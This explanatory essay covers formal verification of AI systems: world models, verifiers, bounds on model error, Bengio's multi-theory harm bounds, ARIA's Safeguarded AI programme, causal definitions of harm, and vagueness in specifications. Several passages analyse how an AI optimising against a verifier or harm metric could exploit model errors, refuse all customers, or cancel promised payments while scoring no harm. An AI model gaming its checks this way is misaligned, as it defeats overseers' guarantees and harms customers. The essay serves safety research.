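In the formal version, the AI system is a policy π, which gives a probability for each possible next action based on everything the system has observed and done. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier calculates or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permitted range.

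A verifier can check each output before it takes effect, and the guarantee then holds no matter how the network produced that output. This definition therefore doesn't require anyone to understand the network's weights.

### Claim (c) as a formal statement

A simple outcome claim names a set B of bad states and bounds the probability of reaching one:

P(the system enters B within n steps) ≤ p

If the world model allows several probability distributions, the inequality has to hold for all of them.

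For the shop, one step could be one customer message. A state could record every order, every refund due and every payment sent. B could contain the states in which a refund has gone to an account that isn't the customer's. This leaves out late refunds and wrongful refusals, which would need their own bad states. Let n be 1,000 and p be 0.01.

Suppose that, according to the world model, the agent has at most a 1 in 500 chance of naming a wrong account at each step, whatever has happened before, and the payment service misses at most 1 in 200 of these errors. The probability of a misdirected refund is then at most 1 in 100,000 per step. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of at least one misdirected refund over 1,000 steps is at most 1,000/100,000, or 1 in 100, which proves the claim.

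The whole result rests on the figures of 1 in 500 and 1 in 200, which somebody has to measure.

### If the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues calculate the effect of errors in the model. Suppose someone has proved that a property holds for n steps in the model, and that at each step, if the model has been right so far, it is wrong with probability at most ε. Then the model is right for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, and in that case the property also holds in the real world.

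For ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, the result is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. The remaining 9.5 per cent is far more than the 1 per cent risk the shop thought it was accepting. Adding the two gives a bound of about 10.5 per cent on the probability of a misdirected refund. If the shop handles 1,000 messages a day, 0.905 covers only one day. The figure falls below 0.5 after a week, and after a few months it is too close to zero to provide a useful guarantee.

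The multiplication assumes that the bound ε still applies after any run of steps in which the model was right. If ε is only an overall error rate for each step, the lower bound is 1 − nε, which is 0.9 here. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every model error as breaking the guarantee, when many errors would do no harm.

The harder problem is finding ε, which the proof can't supply. It can be estimated by comparing the model's predictions with events, but showing with 95 per cent confidence that ε is at most 0.0001 takes about 30,000 steps without an error. Even then, the estimate holds for future steps only if the future resembles the past. Dalrymple and colleagues make this point about tests of self-driving cars, where a million safe miles may be weak evidence about the next million if human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars. The framework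 was meant to improve on testing, but estimating ε this way has the same weakness.

An average error rate also gives little assurance if someone is looking for the errors. A fraudster would try to find a kind of message that the model gets wrong. An AI system that searches for profitable plans acceptable to the verifier could find such errors without ill intent, because the model's mistakes may make a plan look unusually good.

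Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs, with a simpler backup system ready to take over if events don't match the model. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited period. A shorter period makes the proof easier, but renewing the approval daily lowers the yearly risk only if the monitor catches errors in the model before customers lose money.

### People as sets of behaviours

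A world model for a refund agent has to include customers, and nobody can write down accurate probabilities for what a person will type next. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to a general AI, and that people might not be able to understand it.

Their alternative is to list what a person might do without saying how likely each action is. The verifier must then prove that the specification holds for every listed behaviour. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian, and computer scientists call a model of this kind nondeterministic. The shop's model could assume only that customers may send any text at any time, an assumption that is easy to write down and certainly true.

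A theorem can cover such a wide set of behaviours that no useful system satisfies it. If the model lets a customer type in a stranger's account number, no agent that pays into whatever account the customer names can guarantee that refunds reach the right person. The shop could exclude this behaviour from the model, but then the theorem wouldn't cover customers who mistype. A better solution is to make the system refund only the card used for the purchase, so that the proof holds whatever account number a customer types.

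Redesign isn't always possible. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs two seconds to stop. If pedestrians in the model can run into the road at 3 metres per second, anyone within 6 metres of the car's path could reach it in that time. To guarantee that it never hits anyone, the car would have to slow down for almost everybody on an ordinary pavement. If pedestrians may also run into the side of a moving car, only a parked car meets the specification. Engineers therefore have to exclude from the model some things that people really do, and the guarantee doesn't cover those cases.

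### Bounding harm over many theories

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the framework, has proposed keeping many theories of the world instead of relying on one model. Bayes' rule gives each theory a weight that rises or falls with the evidence. In 2024 he and his colleagues worked out how to bound the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true. A system using this approach would look for the plausible theory under which an action is most likely to cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high.

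Here is a simplified version. The shop has three theories about refunds to expired cards, and has so far sent 80 such refunds, all of which arrived:

| Theory | Chance that a refund is lost | Weight at the start | Weight after 80 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service forwards refunds to the new card | 1 in 10,000 | 60% | 68.1% |
| The service occasionally loses one | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 31.7% |
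| The service often loses them | 1 in 20 | 10% | 0.2% |

The weighted average risk for the next refund is about 1 in 2,100. But if the last theory is true, the risk is 1 in 20, over a hundred times higher. A cautious shop could discard a theory only when its weight falls below a hundredth of its starting value, and use the highest risk among the remaining theories as its bound. After 80 refunds, the shop still can't discard the last theory, so the bound is 1 in 20. After 93 refunds without a loss, it can, and the bound drops to 1 in 1,000.

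A rule that discards a theory when its weight falls to a hundredth of its starting value has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever discarding the true theory. A theory's weight falls that far only if the data were at least 100 times as probable under the weighted average of all the theories as under that theory. Under the average, the probabilities of all the runs of data that would first cause the true theory's removal add up to at most 1, so under the true theory they add up to at most 1/100.

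The argument needs strong assumptions. The true theory must be on the list from the start. If a thief inside the payment service is diverting refunds and no theory on the list includes that possibility, the bound may not hold. Each theory must also assign a probability to harm, which requires a definition of harm.

The weights are also hard to compute. Dalrymple and colleagues say that exact calculation is usually infeasible, so they suggest training neural networks to approximate the weights and expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. But a guarantee that the error eventually vanishes doesn't establish how large it is when someone uses the network. A rich enough list of theories may also always contain a plausible one in which any given action ends in disaster. The rule would then block every action, much as too wide a set of human behaviours does.

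### Whether anyone can build the models

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that using a world model doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why.

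Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This helps because people can test explicit assumptions. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and a formal proof may lead people to trust it more than they should. Hatfield-Dodds's method would also produce a list of assumptions, but without a theorem connecting them to safety. The theorem is worth the extra work where people can test the assumptions well.

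Another, bolder defense of the framework is that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and such an AI could exist only if sufficiently accurate models of the world were possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because an AI carrying out a plan needs to predict the results of only one course of action and can correct its mistakes along the way, while a guarantee has to cover everything that might happen. The AI's knowledge might also be spread across billions of weights in a form that no person could check.

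The two sides seem furthest apart on biology. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. He says this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. A full simulation is certainly far off. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, one of the simplest that can live.

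Defenders of the framework answer that the proposal is narrower, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesizers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens". A machine could compare each order with a fixed list of dangerous sequences and refuse any match. The claim that it does so is about inputs and outputs, and needs no model of the human body. But this check would miss a new pathogen, or a known one that a customer ordered in short pieces from several suppliers.

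But in another example from the same paper, the system must reject any sequence that could help produce pathogens or toxic chemicals, using a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is sound against that version. The world models in the paper's other examples vary just as widely. Translating code from C to Rust requires a model of little more than the permitted inputs and the attacker's abilities, while a medical agent needs a model of the human body.

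Omohundro has argued that critics underestimate how well physics is understood. The known laws cover everything that happens at everyday energies, and engineers have reliable models of fluids, circuits and materials. He also points out that a proof about a physical system doesn't have to simulate it. For example, a weight on a spring obeys m·a = −k·x, where m is its mass, a its acceleration, k the stiffness of the spring and x the weight's distance from its rest position. It follows that the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is the speed, never changes, so the weight stays within √(2E/k) of its rest position however long it moves.

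Similar proofs work for systems that involve chance. Suppose a function V is never negative, is at least 1 in every bad state, starts at 0.01 and never rises on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching a bad state is then at most 0.01. As with proofs in general, checking that V meets these conditions can be much easier than finding it.

This is a good answer for power grids and pumps, which engineers can design to have such a function. It helps less with a human body or a society, for which nobody has found one. Proofs also need premises. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells, which they would infer cautiously from data. The amount of data may be enormous. In 2024, scientists at Google and Harvard mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth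 of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, his co-author on the framework, accept many of these difficulties. But they expect AI to make formal methods far less work, and AI-assisted attackers to make them more necessary. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that they were right about proofs. AI may speed up modelling too, but confirming that a model of the immune system is accurate takes experiments, which a proof checker can't replace.

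Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified systems can compete. He expects that machine learning, at the tasks it does best, will beat explicitly written software, and he thinks people will quickly turn harmless tools into agents by running them in a loop. The framework partly avoids this objection because it can check the outputs of an ordinary neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues add that specifications and verification methods are reusable, so later systems would take less work to verify. Still, an agent that must wait for a proof before each action will be slower than one that doesn't, and it will have to give up good plans that nobody can prove safe. Companies may accept these limits for a power station, but they are unlikely to accept them for a general assistant unless the law requires it.

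### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple led the programme from its launch in 2024 until Nora Ammann succeeded him, and he is now an adviser.

The programme originally planned to show that AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

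In late 2025 the programme cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI systems that would use its tools, and moved £18 million to the tools themselves. The main reason was faster progress in AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he expected general models to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between critical systems, such as power grids and air traffic control. ARIA later dropped a second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, but let existing projects finish.

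Much of the work so far has been theoretical. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates, and some of the teams have finished. Together they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of these languages. One language has to accommodate chance, Knightian uncertainty, continuous physical processes and neural networks. It should be able to express specifications such as a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

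A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved. It is now working with companies to test possible uses. The main product, an open-source toolkit that would let many AI agents write and verify models together, was still being built in mid-2026. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

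Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that parties who barely trust each other could all check the same proof, but they passed over one problem rather quickly. A buyer who checks a proof about a DNA synthesizer also has to know that the machine in her laboratory is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes. Ammann's 2026 thesis lists this among the questions that still need research. For models of climate, epidemics and the economy, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct.

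Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because the need is urgent and much of the relevant world is software, which has exact rules. Because those rules make software easier to model, success there would reveal little about whether anyone can adequately model customers, patients or economies. Even so, Ammann wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

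## Formal definitions of harm

Bengio's bound depends on a definition of harm, which philosophers have struggled to provide. In 2012 Ben Bradley called the concept a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it with better-behaved ones. Computer scientists have since written exact definitions. Like many philosophers, they started by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise.

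### Causal models and the counterfactual account

A causal model is a set of variables with equations, each of which gives the value of one variable from the values of its causes. Facts from outside the model, called the context, determine the remaining values. Suppose P is 1 if the refund agent pays, A is 1 if the customer's account is open, and M is 1 if she gets her money. Each is 0 otherwise, so M = P × A. If the agent refused and the account was open, M is 0. To find out what would have happened if the agent had paid, we keep the context, set P to 1 and recalculate. A is still 1, so M becomes 1. A claim about what would have happened is called a counterfactual.

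According to the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, write this in three clauses. Let O be the outcome for the person, and let the utility u(o) measure how good outcome o is for her. The act X = x harms her if, for some alternative act x′ and some outcome o′:

- X = x and O = o are what actually happened.
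- O would have been o′ if X had been x′.
- u(o) < u(o′).

By this definition, the refusal harmed the customer.

### A definition with a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern propose a different definition, which adds a default utility d, roughly how well off the person could expect to be. An act X = x with outcome o harms her if there is an alternative x′ such that:

- **H1.** u(o) < d, so she ends up below the default.
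- **H2.** For some outcome o′ with u(o) < u(o′), doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

The act *strictly* harms her if a third clause also holds for that alternative:

- **H3.** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would really have led to.

H2 uses "caused" in a technical sense that Halpern had worked out earlier. To test whether x caused o, we may hold any other variables at their actual values while we change x to x′. If the outcome then changes to o′, x was a cause. (A further condition excludes irrelevant parts of a cause.) The counterfactual account doesn't allow us to hold anything else fixed, so o″ can differ from o′.

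### Three hard cases

The counterfactual account of harm seems to give the wrong answer when a second cause would have done the same damage. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits him that would have killed him anyway. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so on the counterfactual account it didn't harm him. Beckers and colleagues include a variable for "the cannonball kills him", which is actually 0 because he was already dead. If we hold it at 0 and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him. Without that variable in the model, the heart attack wouldn't count as harm under their definition either.

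*Failing to help.* Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account counts this as harm. Under the other definition, the answer depends on the default d. If Robin had no reason to expect clubs, he is at the default, so H1 fails and there is no harm. If he is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, the default is higher and Batman has harmed him.

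The two definitions differ on actions that injure someone but prevent a worse injury. Suppose a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a fence, which injures the driver, Bob. If it had done nothing, the crash would have injured him more severely, so the car did not harm him under the counterfactual account. Under the other definition, we hold fixed the fact that Bob's car did not hit the stationary one, and remove the turn into the fence. Bob is then unhurt, so H1 and H2 hold and the car harmed him. H3 fails because doing nothing would actually have been worse, so the harm isn't strict.

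Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes this option and he is right about his driving, he was harmed under both definitions.

| Case | Counterfactual account | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack just before the cannonball | No harm | Harm |
| Keeping the golf clubs | Harm | No harm, unless Robin could expect them |
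| Hitting the fence, if the only alternative was to do nothing | No harm | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Hitting the fence, if the car could have alerted Bob | Harm | Strict harm |

The newer definition handles these cases better, but it has its own counterexamples. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will fire if he doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. A rescue attempt couldn't have saved him. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so by this definition the officer harmed him. That verdict is doubtful, even though the same method gave the right answer about the heart attack.

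### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson also measure how much harm an action causes. They keep the counterfactual comparison but make it with a chosen default action, such as giving no treatment. The expected harm of an action a is the average, over everything that might be true of the person, of

max(0, utility under the default action − utility under a)

Expected benefit is defined the same way, with the two utilities swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in average utility between a and the default.

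The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent.

| | Recover | Would have died untreated, but recover | Would have recovered untreated, but die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

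A system that looks only at recovery rates can't tell the treatments apart. Doctors, according to Richens and colleagues, systematically prefer treatment 1.

The 10 per cent harm for treatment 2 is half of the 20 per cent of patients it kills. This assumes that the fatal reaction is equally common among patients who would have recovered untreated and those who wouldn't. A trial can't confirm the assumption, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Recovery rates of 50 per cent without treatment and 80 per cent with it are compatible with any harm from 0 to 20 per cent. Both treatments have these rates, so the figure of zero harm for treatment 1 comes from knowing how the drug works.

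For the same treatments, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) puts the harm at 16 per cent for treatment 1 and 20 per cent for treatment 2. It compares each treatment with every alternative, and treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of the 20 per cent of patients who die under treatment 1. The figure for treatment 2 appears to cover everyone it kills, including patients whom the disease would have killed anyway. Richens and colleagues reply that people don't usually call a medicine harmful because another one would have worked better. Treatment 1 is less harmful under both definitions, but a specification that allowed harm to at most 5 per cent of patients would permit it under Richens and colleagues' definition and forbid it under the other.

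### Objectives that ignore counterfactuals

A developer might try to avoid counterfactuals by giving deaths after treatment 2 a lower score than deaths after treatment 1. Richens and colleagues prove that no such scoring works in every environment. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The system maximises the average of a score J that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. Ordinary reward functions have this form, including those learned from human feedback.
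- There are at least three actions, one of which is the default. For any two of them, the person prefers the best outcome of one to the worst outcome of the other, whichever way round we take them. This excludes people who care so much about which action the system takes that the outcome doesn't matter.
- No hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.

The conclusion is that some change in how actions produce outcomes makes J "strictly harmful", meaning that a policy that maximises J will sometimes choose an action even though another has at least as high an expected utility and causes less expected harm. Retraining the system in the changed environment doesn't prevent this.

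For example, suppose J favours treatment 1, and the drugs then swap mechanisms, so that treatment 1 now cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. The recovery rates are unchanged, so J still favours treatment 1, even though it is now the harmful one.

Richens and colleagues suggest maximising expected utility minus λ times expected harm, where λ > 0 measures how much the person wants to avoid harm. This objective is never strictly harmful, because any action with at least the same expected utility and less expected harm would score higher, so the system would choose that action instead.

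The theorem proves that a bad change exists for each J but doesn't give its probability. The proposed remedy also needs a causal model, which outcome data alone can't supply. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, find a related limit on what observers can learn about an AI system. Even if the system accurately predicts the results of its actions, observers can infer from its behaviour only a range for how much harm it expects to cause.

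### Moral choices as parameters

All these definitions are exact: given a causal model, utilities and a default, one can calculate whether an act was harmful. But choosing those inputs involves answering much of the moral question. Beckers and colleagues compare the golf clubs example with a customer who doesn't tip a waiter. The causal model and utilities can be the same in both cases, so the verdict can depend on the default. The customer harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and tipping is the default, but not in much of Europe, where it isn't.

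The choice of variables matters as much. For example, Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. If the model contains only "rescue" and "no rescue", Veronica did not harm Betty. If it also contains "rescue without a broken arm", Veronica may have harmed her, depending on the default.

Sometimes even the model, the utilities and the default action are not enough to determine whether an action harmed someone. Richens and colleagues describe a thief, Alice, who steals one dollar from Bob and so prevents Eve from stealing two. In another story, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice shoots Bob from a distance to spare him. Both stories have the same equations and the same ranking of outcomes, yet most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, and many that the shooter did not. Since a formula can't give different answers for identical inputs, Richens and colleagues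 add another input, which specifies the causal paths to count. Alice harmed Bob if we ignore her effect on Eve, but not if we include it.

Defining harm to several people requires further choices. A policy certain to injure one particular person has the same expected harm as one that gives each of a thousand people a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same injury, but most people feel differently about the two. *Quantifying Harm* discusses rules that weight probabilities unequally, but someone has to choose the weights.

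Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, since people who disagree can at least see where they disagree. That is useful in a dispute between Bob and a carmaker, but it is a drawback in a proof. A theorem that the refund agent harms no customer might take the default to be "the customer receives every refund the law grants her" or "the customer receives whatever the shop's policy allows", and a proof checker would accept a valid proof of either version.

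### Whether avoiding harm leads to good decisions

*Russian roulette* (2024), by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, argues against giving harm extra weight. Someone must play with one of two revolvers, which kill with probability 1/6 and 1/7. Obviously he should take the second. Suppose that the first is the default and that the two results are independent. Switching saves him if the first revolver would have killed him and the second doesn't, which has probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42. Switching kills him if he would have survived the first revolver and the second kills him, which has probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. If a death caused by switching counts more than 1.2 times as much as a death prevented, he should keep the more dangerous revolver.

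Gelman and Mikhaeil recommend treating each revolver's result as random and calculating the chance of surviving each one before comparing them. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply by applying the same numbers to a judge's decision about bail. Suppose 5/6 of the people she releases, and 6/7 of those on whom she imposes cash bail, commit no new offence before trial. Bail then prevents some offences but also leads some people to offend who otherwise wouldn't have. They argue that the judge could reasonably give extra weight to the harm the state itself causes. They also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided the person ranks whole sets of possible outcomes, including those that didn't happen.

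This answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't make the weights right for every use. A player who keeps the worse revolver is consistent but more likely to die. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) similarly argues that when the outcome is death, a public policy that gives harm extra weight will generally let more people die.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, find a different problem when there are more than two options. They imagine three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis:

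| | Results | Average rank (1 = death, 6 = full cure) |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent TB (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get highly resistant TB (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get moderately resistant TB (3), 1/6 recover fully (6) | 3.5 |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least half of patients and harm the rest. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. Yet compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm at least two thirds of patients. A hospital that adopted any new treatment that helped at least as many patients as it harmed would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than if they had not been treated. Under the same rule, it would then stop treating them, and it could repeat the cycle.

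Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which can't produce a cycle. But the ranking then depends on the utilities assigned to the six outcomes. They give one reasonable-looking set that puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another that reverses the order.

The measure of Richens and colleagues avoids the cycle if the default stays fixed, because each action then gets a single score. The cycle can return if the default is "whatever we do now" and changes with each decision.

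### Optimising against an imperfect definition

A flawed definition of harm is more dangerous when a system searches for the actions that score best under it than when people use it to judge acts after the fact. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already uses the share of people whom an action leaves worse off in training decision-making systems.

If the default action is to do nothing, a refund agent that turns away every customer causes no harm, because it always takes the default action. Definitions that use a default utility have a gap in H1, under which no act harms a person who ends up at or above the default. A thief who takes half of a lottery winner's prize therefore might not count as harming the winner. A profit-seeking agent under a strict rule against harm could cancel every discount and goodwill payment it had promised without breaking the rule, because each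 customer would end up exactly at the default.

A slight reduction in the weight on harm, λ, can also cause a large jump in risk. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an AI assistant manages an investment with an expected return of 100 dollars and a standard deviation of 100 dollars. It can multiply the stake by up to 20 or make a trade that is guaranteed to add 10 dollars. Harm is any loss compared with leaving the investment alone. Expected return and expected harm both grow in proportion to the increase in the stake, so a moderate stake is never the best choice. The assistant makes the safe trade if λ is above about 12, but multiplies the stake by 20 if λ is slightly lower.

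A system whose objective leaves out harm can cause much more of it for a small gain in benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, Richens and colleagues found that going somewhat below the most effective dose, which such a system would choose, cut expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent.

### Danger

A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has harmed nobody, but his driving was dangerous. A patient may suffer a very rare reaction to a medicine that was not dangerous by ordinary standards. Danger is a raised probability of harm, and a simple formal statement is that action a is dangerous if

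P(harm if a) − P(harm if b) > t

Bounding the probability of harm requires a definition of harm, a probability model, a baseline b and a threshold t. Engineers usually speak of risk, which also accounts for the severity of the harm. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces the same wording to an international guide that underlies many safety standards.

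The probability of harm depends on how the event is defined. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that the chance of harm in one interaction may be tiny while the chance of some harm during a year is large. If the refund agent misdirects 1 payment per 100,000 messages and handles 1,000 messages a day, the probability that it misdirects at least one payment in a year is about 97 per cent.

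The same agent can be dangerous or not depending on the baseline. An agent that pays refunds makes it more likely that a refund goes to a stranger than if no refunds were paid, but less likely than if a clerk who makes twice as many mistakes paid them. AI companies often report "marginal risk", the difference in risk from some baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they have no common baseline and that some compare their models with competitors'. If competitors' models are the baseline, each new model could add an acceptable amount of risk to the last while the total kept rising. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) instead recommends measuring how much harm AI adds to what people would cause without it.

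Whether to combine probability with severity is a further choice. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected harm over a period, which is the sum of each harm multiplied by its probability. Under this definition, an extreme harm can count as a small risk if it is unlikely enough. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act doesn't follow this definition, because it bans some uses based on their severity alone.

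The threshold can't be calculated either. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists the decisions needed to set one: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to deal with uncertainty. Companies have a reason to choose the answers that suit them, a practice Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". For example, a company could collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for estimates under several interpretations.

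## Vague and open-ended concepts in safety requirements

A regulator can ask for risk estimates under several interpretations of "harm" only if somebody can list the interpretations. Two features of ordinary words, vagueness and open texture, make this difficult. A concept is vague if it has borderline cases that no further facts would settle. It has open texture if it has been precise so far but an unforeseen case could make it unclear whether the concept applies. Both problems differ from the translation mistakes in the sorting specifications, where the engineer knew what she meant but wrote down something else.

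"Promptly" is a vague word. If a shop promises to answer complaints promptly, an answer within a minute keeps the promise and an answer after a month breaks it. If the answer comes after two days, there may be no further fact that would settle whether the shop kept its promise. The shop can solve the problem by promising an answer within 24 hours.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced open texture in his 1945 paper "Verifiability", which Shapiro and Roberts quote at length in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019). Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. The way people have used the word "cat" doesn't settle whether such a creature is one. In another example, a substance passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture, because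 nobody knows in advance where the next gap will appear.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) objects that Waismann didn't clearly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. If people don't know whether a creature is a cat, a DNA test might help, but if the meaning of "cat" doesn't settle the case, they have to decide whether to apply the word.

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the same difficulty in law, using the example of a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is debatable. A judge could define a vehicle as anything that normally travels on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. That definition would ban a child's electric toy car but allow bicycles and aeroplanes.

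Even the clear cases can become doubtful. Legal scholar Frederick Schauer recounts a reply by Lon Fuller, who asked about patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is much less clear that the rule against vehicles should keep it out.

### How logic handles borderline cases

Borderline cases cause trouble for ordinary logic. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, the premises are that a one-day-old human being is a child and that anyone who is a child at n days old is still a child a day later. Applying the second premise 36,499 times leads to the conclusion that a 100-year-old is a child. In ordinary logic, this conclusion can be avoided only if childhood has a last day. Some philosophers accept that it does, but say nobody can know which day it is.

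Others say that a vague word has many acceptable sharpenings, such as "under 16" and "under 18" for "child". On this view, called supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "He is a child or he isn't" is therefore true even of a borderline case. An awkward result is that "there is a last day of childhood" is also true, because every sharpening has one.

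A third approach gives each sentence a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The usual rule for "A and B" takes the lower of the two degrees. If "Donald is bald" has degree 0.5, then so does the contradiction "Donald is bald and Donald is not bald". The approach also requires an exact degree for every borderline case.

Truth on every sharpening is the most useful of these ideas for a safety proof. Suppose the acceptable readings of "promptly" range from one hour to two days. A proof that the refund agent answers every complaint within an hour covers them all. In a longer requirement, the strictest reading of a word may be broad or narrow, depending on the word's place in the sentence. "Answer recent complaints promptly" is hardest to satisfy if "recent" is read broadly and "promptly" narrowly. The limits of the acceptable range are vague too, but the shop can choose a cautious limit and prove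 more than it needs to. This method doesn't work for open texture, because nobody can list the acceptable readings for a case that nobody has imagined.

### An argument against formal safety requirements

Open texture suggests a general argument that formal safety requirements must fail. (A formal predicate is the counterpart of a concept in a formal language, such as "Vehicle(x)".)

- Safety requirements use concepts with open texture.
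- A formal predicate fixes its answer for every case in advance.
- A powerful AI system will meet or create cases that nobody foresaw.
- Therefore, some of the fixed answers will be wrong.

Waismann claimed only that most empirical concepts have open texture, and some safety requirements use no concepts that have it. For example, the claim that the agent's program can't write outside its folder uses only terms that the operating system defines for every case.

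Scientific terms may be another exception. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, and many philosophers expect science to settle any new case. Shapiro and Roberts take no side, but they note that such terms apply only in worlds sufficiently like ours. This limit doesn't matter for engineering, where specifications only need to cover the physics of our world. But most safety requirements also mention people, consent or injury, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" has edge cases on which people disagree.

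A completely defined predicate has a fixed answer for every case, but a formal statement can leave a predicate partly undefined. A park authority might adopt only two axioms, that every car is a vehicle and that no pram is one. Any theorem that follows from them remains true whatever the authority later decides about electric scooters, but very little follows. To prove that a gate lets in no vehicles, the authority would have to show that the gate stops everything except prams, since anything else might count as a vehicle.

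Even a complete definition requires some judgement to apply. To apply Hart's three-part definition to a hoverboard, somebody must first decide whether a board floating an inch above the path travels on land.

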